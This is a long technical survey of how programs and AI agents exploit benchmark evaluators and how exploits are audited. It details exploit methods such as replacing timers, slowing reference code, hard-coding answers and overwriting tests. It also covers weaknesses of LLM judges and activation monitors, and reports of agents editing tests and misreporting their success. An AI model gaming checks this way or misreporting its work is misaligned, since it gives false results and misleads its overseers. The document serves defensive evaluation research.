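A list of coordinates cannot tamper with the code that scores it, but a running program sometimes can. This is a particular problem for kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), because the evaluator has to run them to time them. KernelBench, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks, checks a candidate's output against that of a reference program, within a tolerance, and then times both. The score is

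speed-up = reference time / candidate time

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, collected 15 exploits of KernelBench from public reports by other teams. Eleven of them target the timing or the correctness check. The main types, with a defence for each, are:

| Exploit | Why it raises the score | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding work from the timer | A GPU can run several queues of work at once, and the timer watches only one | Wait for every queue to finish before stopping the clock |
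| Postponing the work | The calculation happens later, during the untimed correctness check | Reject outputs that are only promises to calculate |
| Reusing an earlier answer | The evaluator repeats an input, or leaves the reference's answer in memory | Use fresh inputs and run the reference separately |
| Altering the clock | The timer is an ordinary Python function that a candidate can replace | Save the original function before loading the candidate |
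| Slowing the reference | The score is a ratio, so a slower reference raises it | Run the reference in a process that the candidate cannot reach |

Some candidates call the library routine they were supposed to replace. Their output is correct, and their speed-up comes from one of the tricks in the table. A static check, which reads the code without running it, can look for such calls.

Three of the exploits take advantage of the test data rather than tampering with the evaluator. Suppose a kernel has to compute the average squared difference between two lists of a million random numbers, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. The answer is nearly always within 0.01 of 2, so an extremely fast program that ignores its input and returns 2 would pass a test with a tolerance of 1%. Isolating the program does not prevent this. A better defence is to multiply all the numbers by a secret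 factor s, which changes the correct answer to about 2s².

The last of the 15 is hardly an exploit. It skips steps that cannot change the result, such as taking the maximum of a single number, and an optimising compiler would do the same. Using lower numerical precision is another borderline case. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if its speed-up was at least 12, partly because they considered it arguably legitimate that some kernels with speed-ups between 10 and 12 had used a less precise number format.

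### Code checks, secrecy and isolation

Google Cloud recommends several checks for the Python programs that AlphaEvolve writes. One searches a program's syntax tree, a structured representation of its code, and rejects the program if it uses names such as `os`, `eval` or `getattr`. These names let a program reach the operating system, run text as code or look up parts of other objects. This check can miss exploits because Python offers many other routes to the same functions. It also rejects legitimate programs, since `getattr` has many ordinary uses.

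A second check compares the code outside the evolve block with the original. This enforces the boundary, which OpenEvolve did not do, but only in the program's text. A candidate that replaces the timer at runtime would still pass, because it leaves every line outside the block unchanged.

The guide also advises running the program twice on the same input and requiring the same output. That catches a program whose score depends on luck, but a program that stores its first answer and returns it the second time will still pass. Finishing within microseconds is another warning sign, because it suggests that the program contains a stored answer. In a kernel search, a short run time is the goal, so the designer needs a different threshold. One option is to calculate the shortest time the hardware allows. If a GPU can move 3 terabytes of data per second, adding two one-gigabyte lists must take at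 least a millisecond, because the GPU has to read two gigabytes and write one, so a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong.

Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds, which make the test data the same on every run and the scores comparable. However, a program that discovers a fixed seed can prepare its answers in advance. The hardened KernelBench evaluator instead uses seeds that a program cannot predict. A designer can keep scores comparable and the seed unpredictable by drawing one secret seed for the whole search and storing it where the programs cannot read it, though repeated scoring on the same data still allows the search to overfit.

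The guide's last suggestion is to put the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see. Evidence from Zhong and colleagues suggests that this helps, but not enough. On one KernelBench task, a model that could read the evaluator saw that the score was a ratio, found the reference program in memory and made it do useless work, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862. This approach appeared twice when models had access to the code, and in none of 49 attempts when they did not. On another task, however, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attacks on the original evaluator without seeing its code. Running the candidate and the evaluator in separate processes is a stronger defence than hiding the file, because a candidate in the same process can alter the evaluator even if the model has never seen its code.

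### Letting one model attack and another repair

Designers usually harden an evaluator after somebody notices an exploit. Zhong and colleagues wanted to find exploits first, and began by measuring how common they were. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent works at a command line, and told three leading models to pass the tests without doing the work. The models could not see the test code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). An LLM judge separated the exploits from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. The 16% figure doesn't show how often these models would cheat unprompted, and stronger models could well break more of the tasks.

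Many tasks had several loopholes. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed this task by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that prints the expected text. Blocking any one of these methods would have left the others open.

The hacker-fixer loop therefore repeats the repair. It gives three roles to language models:

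1. The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It has three attempts, and if they all fail, the loop stops.
2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits the evaluator to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the new evaluator replaces the old one. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

Without the solver, the fixer could block every attack by making the tests impossible to pass.

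Two additions make the hacker and fixer more effective. First, the hacker is allowed to read the evaluator's code, so a weak model can find exploits that a stronger one might later find without reading it. Second, fixers working on different tasks share their patches. All the KernelBench tasks use the same scoring code, and the final evaluator for the task the investigators studied contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself.

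Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, served as both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then tested the results with stronger models, which could not see the evaluator. Some attacks followed a published exploit, and the model devised others itself.

| Share that passed the evaluator | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
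| Known exploits, carried out by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Honest solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

With neither shared patches nor access to the code, 52% of the known exploits still worked on KernelBench, and Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks succeeded as often as before. Shared patches alone cut the rate for known exploits to 6%, and access to the code alone cut it to 2%. All the experiments cost about $5,000 in model fees, which is cheap if many later searches will use the same evaluator.

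### The patch that blocked honest kernels

The KernelBench results after hardening reflect a repair that Zhong and colleagues made after the loop finished. Before this repair, the evaluator blocked every attack but also rejected every honest kernel that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote.

To save money, the researchers used a fixed reference solution as the solver on KernelBench instead of a language model. The reference solution never called `load_inline`, the standard PyTorch function for compiling a custom kernel, even though the example in the task instructions uses it. One patch disabled a Python module that attackers could use to inspect the evaluator, but `load_inline` needs the same module. The loop kept the patch because the reference solution still passed.

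In the eleventh round, a fixer tested its evaluator on a small program that used `load_inline`. The program failed, so the fixer narrowed the patch. The evaluator then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest kernels, but only 22% of Claude's. Claude's kernels tended to set up their own connection to the GPU's mathematics library, and a different patch broke that connection by starting a new thread for every timing. In the next two rounds, the fixer undid this partial repair by copying the broader version of the first patch back from the shared collection.

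After the loop, the researchers showed the fixer one honest kernel that the evaluator had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed both rules. The evaluator then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked every attack.

Attack rates can mislead when reported alone. After five rounds, an earlier version of the evaluator let through only 5% of Gemini's versions of the known exploits, down from 62%, but it also rejected every honest kernel. When the investigators relaxed the two rules, the attack rate rose to 41%. Much of the apparent security had come from rejecting almost everything. From the eighth round onwards, they could relax the same rules without letting any attacks through.

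A language model used as the solver would probably have caught the `load_inline` fault, but a single solver can still miss other honest approaches, as the difference between Gemini and Claude shows. A program search may produce unusual solutions, so the honest test programs should be as varied as the attacks.

### What an attack rate of zero means

On KernelBench, patches that a weak model wrote stopped attacks by stronger models from two companies. They also stopped exploits that other teams had found, which the loop's hacker had not been shown. This is good evidence that the patches fixed underlying faults rather than just recognising the attacks that prompted them.

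The 0% doesn't show that the evaluator has no exploits left. The hacker that could read the code was still finding new exploits when the investigators stopped the loop after 14 rounds. The 0% also counts an attack as successful only if its reported speed-up was at least 12. A kernel that faked a speed-up of 3 would count as a failed attack, but in a program search it would beat a kernel with a real speed-up of 2.

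The samples are fairly small. Gemini and Claude each made 49 attacks of their own, and with a true success rate of 6%, 49 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. The investigators measured all these rates on one task, multiplying square matrices, because every task shares the same scoring code. That is reasonable for attacks on the timer, but shortcuts that depend on the mathematics of a particular task, such as always returning 2, need separate tests.

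The attackers also never learned whether an attack had worked. The investigators generated the attacks once and scored the same kernels on each version of the evaluator, which is a fair test if the attacker gets no feedback. A program search does get feedback, so it can keep adjusting an exploit that a patch only partly blocks until the exploit works again. A designer who wants to use the loop for program search could test the final evaluator with a short search that rewards successful attacks.

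### Why Terminal Bench stayed vulnerable

Terminal Bench, which tests agents on practical command-line work, was much harder to repair than KernelBench, where a single repair to the timer protected all 100 tasks. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so fixers could share only patches to the common set-up code.

The agents also have more control over how the tests run. A kernel is one component that the evaluator loads, but a Terminal Bench agent works on the machine where the tests will later run, and it can change almost anything there. All eight known exploits replace or interfere with something the tests rely on, such as the Python interpreter or the package installer. The most successful one leaves a background process running that overwrites the tests when they arrive. Hardening reduced its success rate only from 87% to 73%. In formal-proof terms, the attacker controls part of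 the trusted base, and a patch to the tests has to run on that base.

Running the tests on a clean machine, with only the agent's output files copied across, would stop many of these attacks. But some tasks ask the agent to change the machine itself, as in the virtual display example, so their tests have to examine the machine the agent used.

People had proposed all eight exploits, and Zhong and colleagues note that some human discoveries need creative leaps that current agents miss. The loop did better against attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro generated without human help, cutting their success rate by more than half. Program searches are more likely to face model-generated attacks, since language models write their candidates.

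Even with a language model as solver, the hardened tests accepted fewer honest solutions, 65% compared with 76%. The solver shows only that one solution still passes. In one task, the agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model. Some attackers had falsely reported that the fitting had finished, so the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This blocked the false reports, but it also rejected honest programs whose calculations differed because they included a standard correction against overfitting.

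For some tasks, no change to the tests would be enough. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container where the tests run, the result looks the same whether the agent overwrote the file or just deleted it. The difference could be detected only with access to the underlying disk.

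## How are exploits found after the search has run?

An audit can use evidence that the evaluator doesn't have, such as work logs, new tests and other programs from the same search. In the file-deletion task, for example, a log of the agent's commands would show whether it had overwritten the file first. An audit can also take longer over each program, because it can concentrate on the few that somebody intends to use.

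### What 414 software repairs turned out to do

By 2012, GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults in large programs such as the PHP language and the image library libtiff. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined all 414 reported patches (changes to a program's code) in three stages:

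1. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on GenProg's own test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches passed.
2. They read each of the 110 in context and compared it with the developers' own version. For every patch they judged wrong, they wrote a new test that exposed the error. Only five patches were correct, and these covered two of the 105 faults.
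3. They checked whether each of the 110 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. This was true of 104.

The first stage rejected 304 patches that had supposedly passed the same tests, because GenProg's evaluator had not compared outputs properly. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and did not check the image. For PHP, the test script was written in PHP, and the evaluator ran it with the patched version of PHP. The evaluator also read only part of the script's exit status, so a patch that made the script crash could pass.

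The deletions exploited gaps in the tests. Often the only test of a feature was the one that exposed its fault, so removing the feature stopped the test from failing. Some libtiff patches deleted a faulty overflow check and reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality, to see how much deletion alone could achieve. Kali passed the tests for 27 faults and correctly repaired three of them, while GenProg passed the tests for 18 and correctly repaired two. Auditors could check other searches by comparing them with a system that can only take a known shortcut. If that system scores as well as the full search, a high score is poor evidence that the search has done the task.

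Qi and colleagues then repaired the evaluator, added their new tests and ran GenProg again on the faults it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could not generate the correct patches. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space.

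The audit was possible because GenProg's developers had published their patches and test code. Qi and colleagues also wanted to examine PAR, another repair system, but could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests.

### Held-out tests and changed files

Writing a new test for every suspect program takes a lot of work. It is easier to set some tests aside before the search begins. *EvilGenie* measured how well this works on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could read or edit both. *EvilGenie* held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem.

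Across three commercial coding agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers sorted them as follows:

| What the program did | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Exploited the tests, for example by storing the expected answers | 7 |
| Used a heuristic, such as solving small cases and guessing the rest | 3 |
| Solved the problem correctly but too slowly | 3 |
| Missed an unusual case | 1 |

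Four of the 14 alarms were therefore ordinary failures rather than exploits. The held-out tests also missed three heuristic programs from Anthropic's Claude Code, which passed every visible and held-out test because both sets came from the same collection and had the same gaps. Held-out tests detect programs fitted to particular test cases, but not shortcuts that work equally well on new ones.

Another simple check compares the test files before and after the agent's work. In *EvilGenie* it raised six alarms, all for Google's Gemini CLI. In five cases the agent had deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the other, it had edited the test script and removed the time limit. The investigators counted this as an exploit, although the submitted program was correct under the original script. The check therefore caught no incorrect programs. It reliably detects edits to the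 files it compares, but it cannot detect stored answers or a timer that a program replaces in memory.

### Running the program again and checking what is possible

Re-running a finished program on a clean machine with the original tests exposes any reliance on leftover answers in memory, an altered clock or a background process. It does not expose answers stored in the program's code, because they are copied to the new machine with it. The re-run also has the same weaknesses as the original tests. If Qi and colleagues had re-run the original libtiff scripts without comparing the images, the bad patches would have passed again.

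Some scores are impossible whatever the program does. A radius above 1/6 for nine circles must be wrong, as must a positive log score for coin flips. Karwowski and colleagues' test that a statistical program's probabilities total one works in the same way. A GPU kernel cannot beat the hardware's minimum time, which depends on arithmetic as well as on moving data. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through the multiplication of two 4096 × 4096 matrices in 16-bit arithmetic on an Nvidia H100:

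- The multiplication takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, operations. At the chip's peak of 990 trillion per second, they need at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which needs at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The larger figure is the limit. The check takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but it misses moderate exploits. If the reference program takes 0.4 milliseconds, the limit rules out speed-ups above 2.9, but a false speed-up of 2 would pass.

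The limit also assumes that the program has to do all the arithmetic. In some early KernelBench tasks, the formula simplified to a constant. One task took the mean of a softmax, a function that turns a list of n numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The mean is always 1/n, so a program can correctly return that number without reading the list. An auditor who applied the hardware limit to the original formula would wrongly conclude that the program's speed was impossible.

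### How outsiders corrected the AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a program search that rewrote operations from the machine-learning library PyTorch as faster GPU kernels. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported speed-ups of up to 381 times on individual operations and a median of 1.34 times across 250 tasks. They also released about 30,000 of the kernels, with timing data.

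*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that Sakana threw out some early results after discovering that kernels had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. But the company missed another exploit. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the published kernels and found that the system had evaded the correctness check through a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory.

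By 24 February, Sakana had confirmed the flaw. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, the company said the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened the evaluator and promised to revise the paper.

In their September 2025 follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and obtained an average speed-up of 3.13×. After they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49×. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

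A few false speed-ups can dominate an average. Three false 100x speed-ups among 200 tasks add about 1.5 to the mean but barely move the median. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the highest scores, as the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends. Compiling takes at least a minute per kernel, so checking 30,000 kernels would take at least 500 hours on one machine.

Publishing the kernels let a stranger find in days what the company had missed, but by then the headline figures had already spread.

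### How accurate are LLM judges?

An LLM judge can read far more code than a person. In *EvilGenie*, the judge received the problem statement and the finished program, and classified the program as an exploit, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. The investigators tested several judges on 308 submissions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and compared their verdicts with human review:

| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Missed exploits, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Missed exploits, ambiguous problems |
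|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The better judges made almost no errors on clear problems. GPT-5 called some submissions legitimate even though they had failed a held-out test, and it was right every time, so the held-out tests added little to its verdicts.

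On ambiguous problems, the official tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. One problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but its test accepts only (20250126, 1). GPT-5's two misses involved incorrect tests. The agent had written code to match the wrong answer, and the judge, which had no access to the tests, classified this as an honest mistake.

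These results rest on only about a dozen exploits, of which about four were on clear problems. A judge that missed a quarter of all exploits would still catch all four about 32% of the time. The human reviewers also concentrated on the 27 submissions that a detector had flagged and only spot-checked the others, so an exploit that every detector missed would probably have counted as a legitimate program.

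Judges did much worse on TRACE, a deliberately difficult collection of 517 work logs from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Each log is a conversation between a user and a coding agent, with 26 turns on average. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the logs, under instructions to make the exploits subtle, and three software engineers checked them. Exploits of 54 types appear in 268 logs, and the other 249 contain none. The judges did not see the list of types.

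The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it read one log at a time and 63% when it compared several. This rate is a macro F1 score, not the share of exploits caught. It averages how well the judge identifies exploits with how well it identifies honest logs, and penalises both misses and false alarms. With TRACE's mix of logs, a judge that raised no false alarms would score 45% if it caught about 12% of the exploits, and 63% if it caught about 35%. Flagging logs by coin toss would score about 50%, but would also flag half the honest logs.

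Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the first pattern. When it read one log at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the exploits. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it compared ten logs.

Comparing attempts with one another suits program search, which produces many attempts at the same task. Groups of five gave most of the benefit, and judges did better when more of the attempts in a group were free of exploits. If an exploit has spread through the whole population, the auditor may need to add programs from early in the search so that the judge has some without the exploit to compare.

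Judges were best at recognising mechanical exploits, such as edited tests, and much worse at recognising exploits that depended on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. Deshpande and colleagues found three common reasons for misses: judges accepted a bad solution because the user in the log had accepted it, excused it because the agent had been open about it, or treated it as merely poor engineering.

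Asking several models to vote may not help much. The three best judges agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts, while a single model gave the same verdict across repeated runs 90.1% of the time. A second model's verdict was therefore about as independent as a second verdict from the first model.

The gap between the two benchmarks probably reflects the kind of code they contain. Contest problems have precise statements and short solutions, and *EvilGenie* warns that exploits are likely to be easier to spot there than in large projects. GPU code is hard to judge even when it contains no exploit. Lange and colleagues used LLMs to predict whether kernels would compile, access memory correctly and give the right numbers. The LLMs' accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73%, respectively, on sets where guessing would give 50%.

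### How NIST searched its old logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI agents on coding and computer-security tasks. In 2025 it went back through its logs to look for cheating. There were too many to read by hand, so, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes, it built an automated reviewer:

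1. Three language models receive the log, the score and the intended solution, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and a category for anything else.
2. Each model reports what it found, how confident it is on a scale from 1 to 10, and which messages contain the evidence.
3. The system averages the confidence and reports cases that reach 5 or more.
4. People check each report of successful cheating.

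Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, give the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful result:

| Benchmark | How the agents cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Found newer code that already contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
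| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They also come from benchmark tests, where the score does not determine which programs survive, so a program search could have a higher rate.

The main advantage of an audit is that it can find exploits nobody thought to forbid, as the CVE-Bench cases show. In one task, an agent was meant to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data. The evaluator checked only whether the server had stopped, and the instructions did not require the agent to use the flaw. CAISI has since added that requirement.

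Reviewers could find such cases without a description of the exploit because they knew the intended solution. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with overzealous reviewers that flag, for example, any successful solution that differs from the expected one. People can then remove the false alarms and refine the reviewers' instructions. This approach is harder to use in a search for new mathematics or faster code, where there is often no known solution to compare with and a surprising answer may be what the designer wants.

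Logs also record failed attempts. CAISI found that agents often tried to guess the secret answers to security puzzles, and sometimes edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified. None of this worked, and the evaluator restored the original tests before scoring. The final scores would not have revealed these attempts, but a designer can use the logs to see which protections agents are already trying to get around.

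When someone discovers a new exploit, an auditor can check stored logs for it. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could search a project's version history and find the later fix. Because the benchmark publishes its logs, people could measure how much this had affected earlier results. An auditor can also block a suspected exploit and see whether scores fall. CAISI's *Background* reports that when Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted benchmark answers, models' performance dropped by about 15%.

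Logs can also show that an agent's account of its work is wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. In one, the agent mentioned in its reasoning a failing test that it had removed, but said in its final message that it had converted the tests.

### Signals from inside the model

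A language model may take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) looks for these shortcuts by measuring how much reasoning effort an answer takes, since exploiting a loophole can take less effort than solving the problem. The method worked on mathematics and coding tasks with two kinds of loophole. Grouping the answers by their effort scores also revealed loopholes that the investigators had not specified.

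Other methods read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces each word or fragment of code. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor before the model had learned to exploit its evaluator. They had a separate language model write examples of exploits and honest solutions, fed these through the original model, and trained a small network to distinguish the two sets of activations. Reinforcement learning then produced a new version of the model that often exploited its evaluator.

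Without retraining, the monitor flagged every hacked response among 553 from the new version. It also flagged 14 responses classed as honest under the scoring rules, but ten of these contained passages about exploits. In one of the ten, the model had committed to an exploit in its reasoning but stopped before writing an answer.

This is a strong result for one model and one coding environment. However, the training examples showed the types of exploit the researchers expected, and the rules used to label responses matched only known patterns, so the experiment does not show that the monitor would detect an unfamiliar exploit. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which someone who rents a model over the internet usually lacks, and it cannot be used on programs produced by random mutation.

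The monitor adds little cost because it only reads activations that the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that similar monitors could detect requests for help with cyberattacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of an LLM judge. Referring the least certain 8% of cases to an LLM lowered the error rate further. Finding exploits is a different task, but an auditor could also use a monitor for most cases and refer the uncertain ones to an LLM.

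### What human review costs

People often check the programs a detector flags, and false alarms add to their work. *EvilGenie* cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of exploits. Suppose a search produces 5,000 programs and five contain exploits. A judge with those error rates would flag about four of the exploits and 230 honest programs. A person who spent ten minutes on each flagged program would need about 39 hours to review them all.

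A judge that misses fewer exploits may raise more false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of the exploits in agents' logs. It puts the false alarms at 3,000 for every 2,000 real catches, so three out of five alarms that reviewers check would be false.

Long logs also make automated reading expensive. When METR investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them. Most program searches leave much smaller records, but an auditor who wants to read every log should budget for this when planning the search.

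Human reviewers also make mistakes. The engineers who checked the TRACE logs did not always agree on whether a log contained an exploit. In an earlier study, developers answered maintenance questions about code patched by GenProg as accurately as they did for code patched by humans, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues found no indication in that study of whether any developers had noticed that the GenProg patches were wrong. The questions were about maintenance, and a patch that simply deletes a feature leaves less code to maintain.

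## What can an audit guarantee as the search grows?

The AI auditors that OpenTools described missed about 2% of the exploits in agents' logs. That miss rate would be good enough for checking one program picked at random, but a search picks its highest scorer. The more candidates the search tries, the more likely its highest scorer is to be an exploit the auditor would miss.

### How the risk grows with the number of candidates

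Suppose a search produces N programs, each of which is an exploit with probability p, and the auditor misses each exploit with probability m. Assume for now that all these events are independent. Suppose also that every exploit scores higher than every legitimate program, as a fake 100-fold speed-up would in a search for fast kernels.

Each candidate then has probability pm of being an exploit that the auditor misses. A single one is enough to beat all the honest programs, so the accepted winner is honest only if there are none, which has probability (1 − pm)ᴺ. Therefore

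P(winner is an exploit) = 1 − (1 − pm)ᴺ

With p = 0.5% and m = 2%, pm is one in 10,000. The last column gives the miss rate that would keep the risk at 1%.

| Candidates | Average number of exploits | Average number missed | Chance the winner is an exploit | Miss rate needed for 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1 | 63% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.002% |

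The auditor is equally accurate in every row, but a larger search has more chances to produce an exploit that gets past it. To keep the risk constant, a search with ten times as many candidates needs an auditor with a tenth of the miss rate. The judge in METR's results missed 16.7% of exploits, about 800 times the rate needed for 10,000 candidates. A sound check catches every exploit in the class it provably excludes, so the risk from that class stays at zero however large the search.

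### Auditing from the top score downwards

The auditor can start with the highest-scoring program, work downwards and stop at the first one that passes. This selects the same program as auditing all 10,000 and taking the best that passed, so the risk is still 63%, but it takes only about 32 audits on average. Even an auditor that never missed an exploit would need only about 51, to reject 50 exploits and accept one honest program.

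Working downwards also avoids most false alarms, because the auditor reaches the honest programs only after rejecting every exploit, and it usually accepts the first honest program it sees.

The time saved can be used to check each program more thoroughly. A second audit that also misses 2% would cut the combined miss rate to 0.04%, and the risk at 10,000 candidates to 2%, if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

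### When the same exploit gets past every judge

Different judges often make the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, got past at least six of eight LLM judges.

Exploits that use the same trick are also likely to get past an auditor together. Suppose all 50 exploits in a search use one trick, and the auditor has a 2% chance of not recognising it. The auditor then catches all 50 or none, so the risk of missing an exploit is 2% whether there are 10,000 candidates or 100,000. With ten unrelated tricks, the risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. The risk therefore depends on how many different tricks the search finds, and the original formula overstates it. Repeating the audit adds little protection, because an auditor that misses a trick once will probably miss it again.

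A majority vote can even increase the share of exploits among accepted programs. Suppose a judge accepts an honest program on 90% of readings. It always catches 70% of the exploits, but accepts each of the other 30% on 80% of readings. A single reading then accepts 24% of exploits. A majority vote over three readings accepts 27%, which is 1.12 times as many, while acceptance of honest programs rises only 1.08 times, from 90% to 97%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers precision whenever it multiplies false acceptances by more than true ones, and found that real LLM judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. Rejecting a program if the judge flags it on any of the three readings would let through only 15% of exploits in this example, but would also reject 27% of honest programs.

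The candidates may not be independent either, because searches often show a language model earlier programs to build on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A program search could therefore have a low exploit rate until its first exploit appears and a much higher one afterwards.

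### When honest programs can match the top score

If exploits score no better than honest programs, selection does not favour them. The winner is then like a random draw from the accepted programs, and with the original numbers the risk that it is an exploit is about 0.01%, however large the search is.

Most searches fall between these extremes. Iyengar shows that, as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the top scorer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among candidates with the highest attainable score. Suppose the highest score means passing every test, which one candidate in 1,000 does honestly and one in 10,000 does through an exploit that the auditor misses. The risk of selecting an exploit is about 6% with 1,000 candidates and levels off at about 9% as the search grows, because one in eleven of the top scorers that pass the audit is an exploit.

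In a search for speed, no legitimate program can match a sufficiently large fake speed-up, so the risk of selecting a fake keeps rising towards certainty as the search grows. A designer can limit this risk by capping the score at a level that legitimate programs can reach, but the search then gets no extra reward for finding faster programs.

### What a clean random sample shows

An auditor can estimate the share of programs that contain exploits, p, by checking programs at random. The chance that n independent programs contain no exploits is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the auditor checks n programs and none contains an exploit, p is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). For example, a clean sample of 300 puts p below about 1%.

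The rule assumes that the auditor would recognise an exploit. If it misses half of them, the upper bound doubles.

In a search with 10,000 candidates, a random sample of 300 that contains no exploits could still leave nearly 100 undetected. It also provides little evidence about the winner, which the search chose for its exceptional score. If only one of the 10,000 programs is an exploit and it has the top score, a random sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time, while an auditor who starts with the highest-scoring program will examine it first.

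The rule of three also limits what anyone can prove about an auditor. An auditor would have to catch about 15,000 known exploits without a miss to show that its miss rate is below 0.02%. TRACE has 268 logs that contain exploits, so a perfect result there would show only that the miss rate is below about 1.1%. At that rate, a search with 10,000 candidates and p = 0.5% would still have a 43% risk. These bounds also assume that the search's exploits resemble those in the test collection, which may well be untrue of a search for unfamiliar programs.

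### Sampling until something passes

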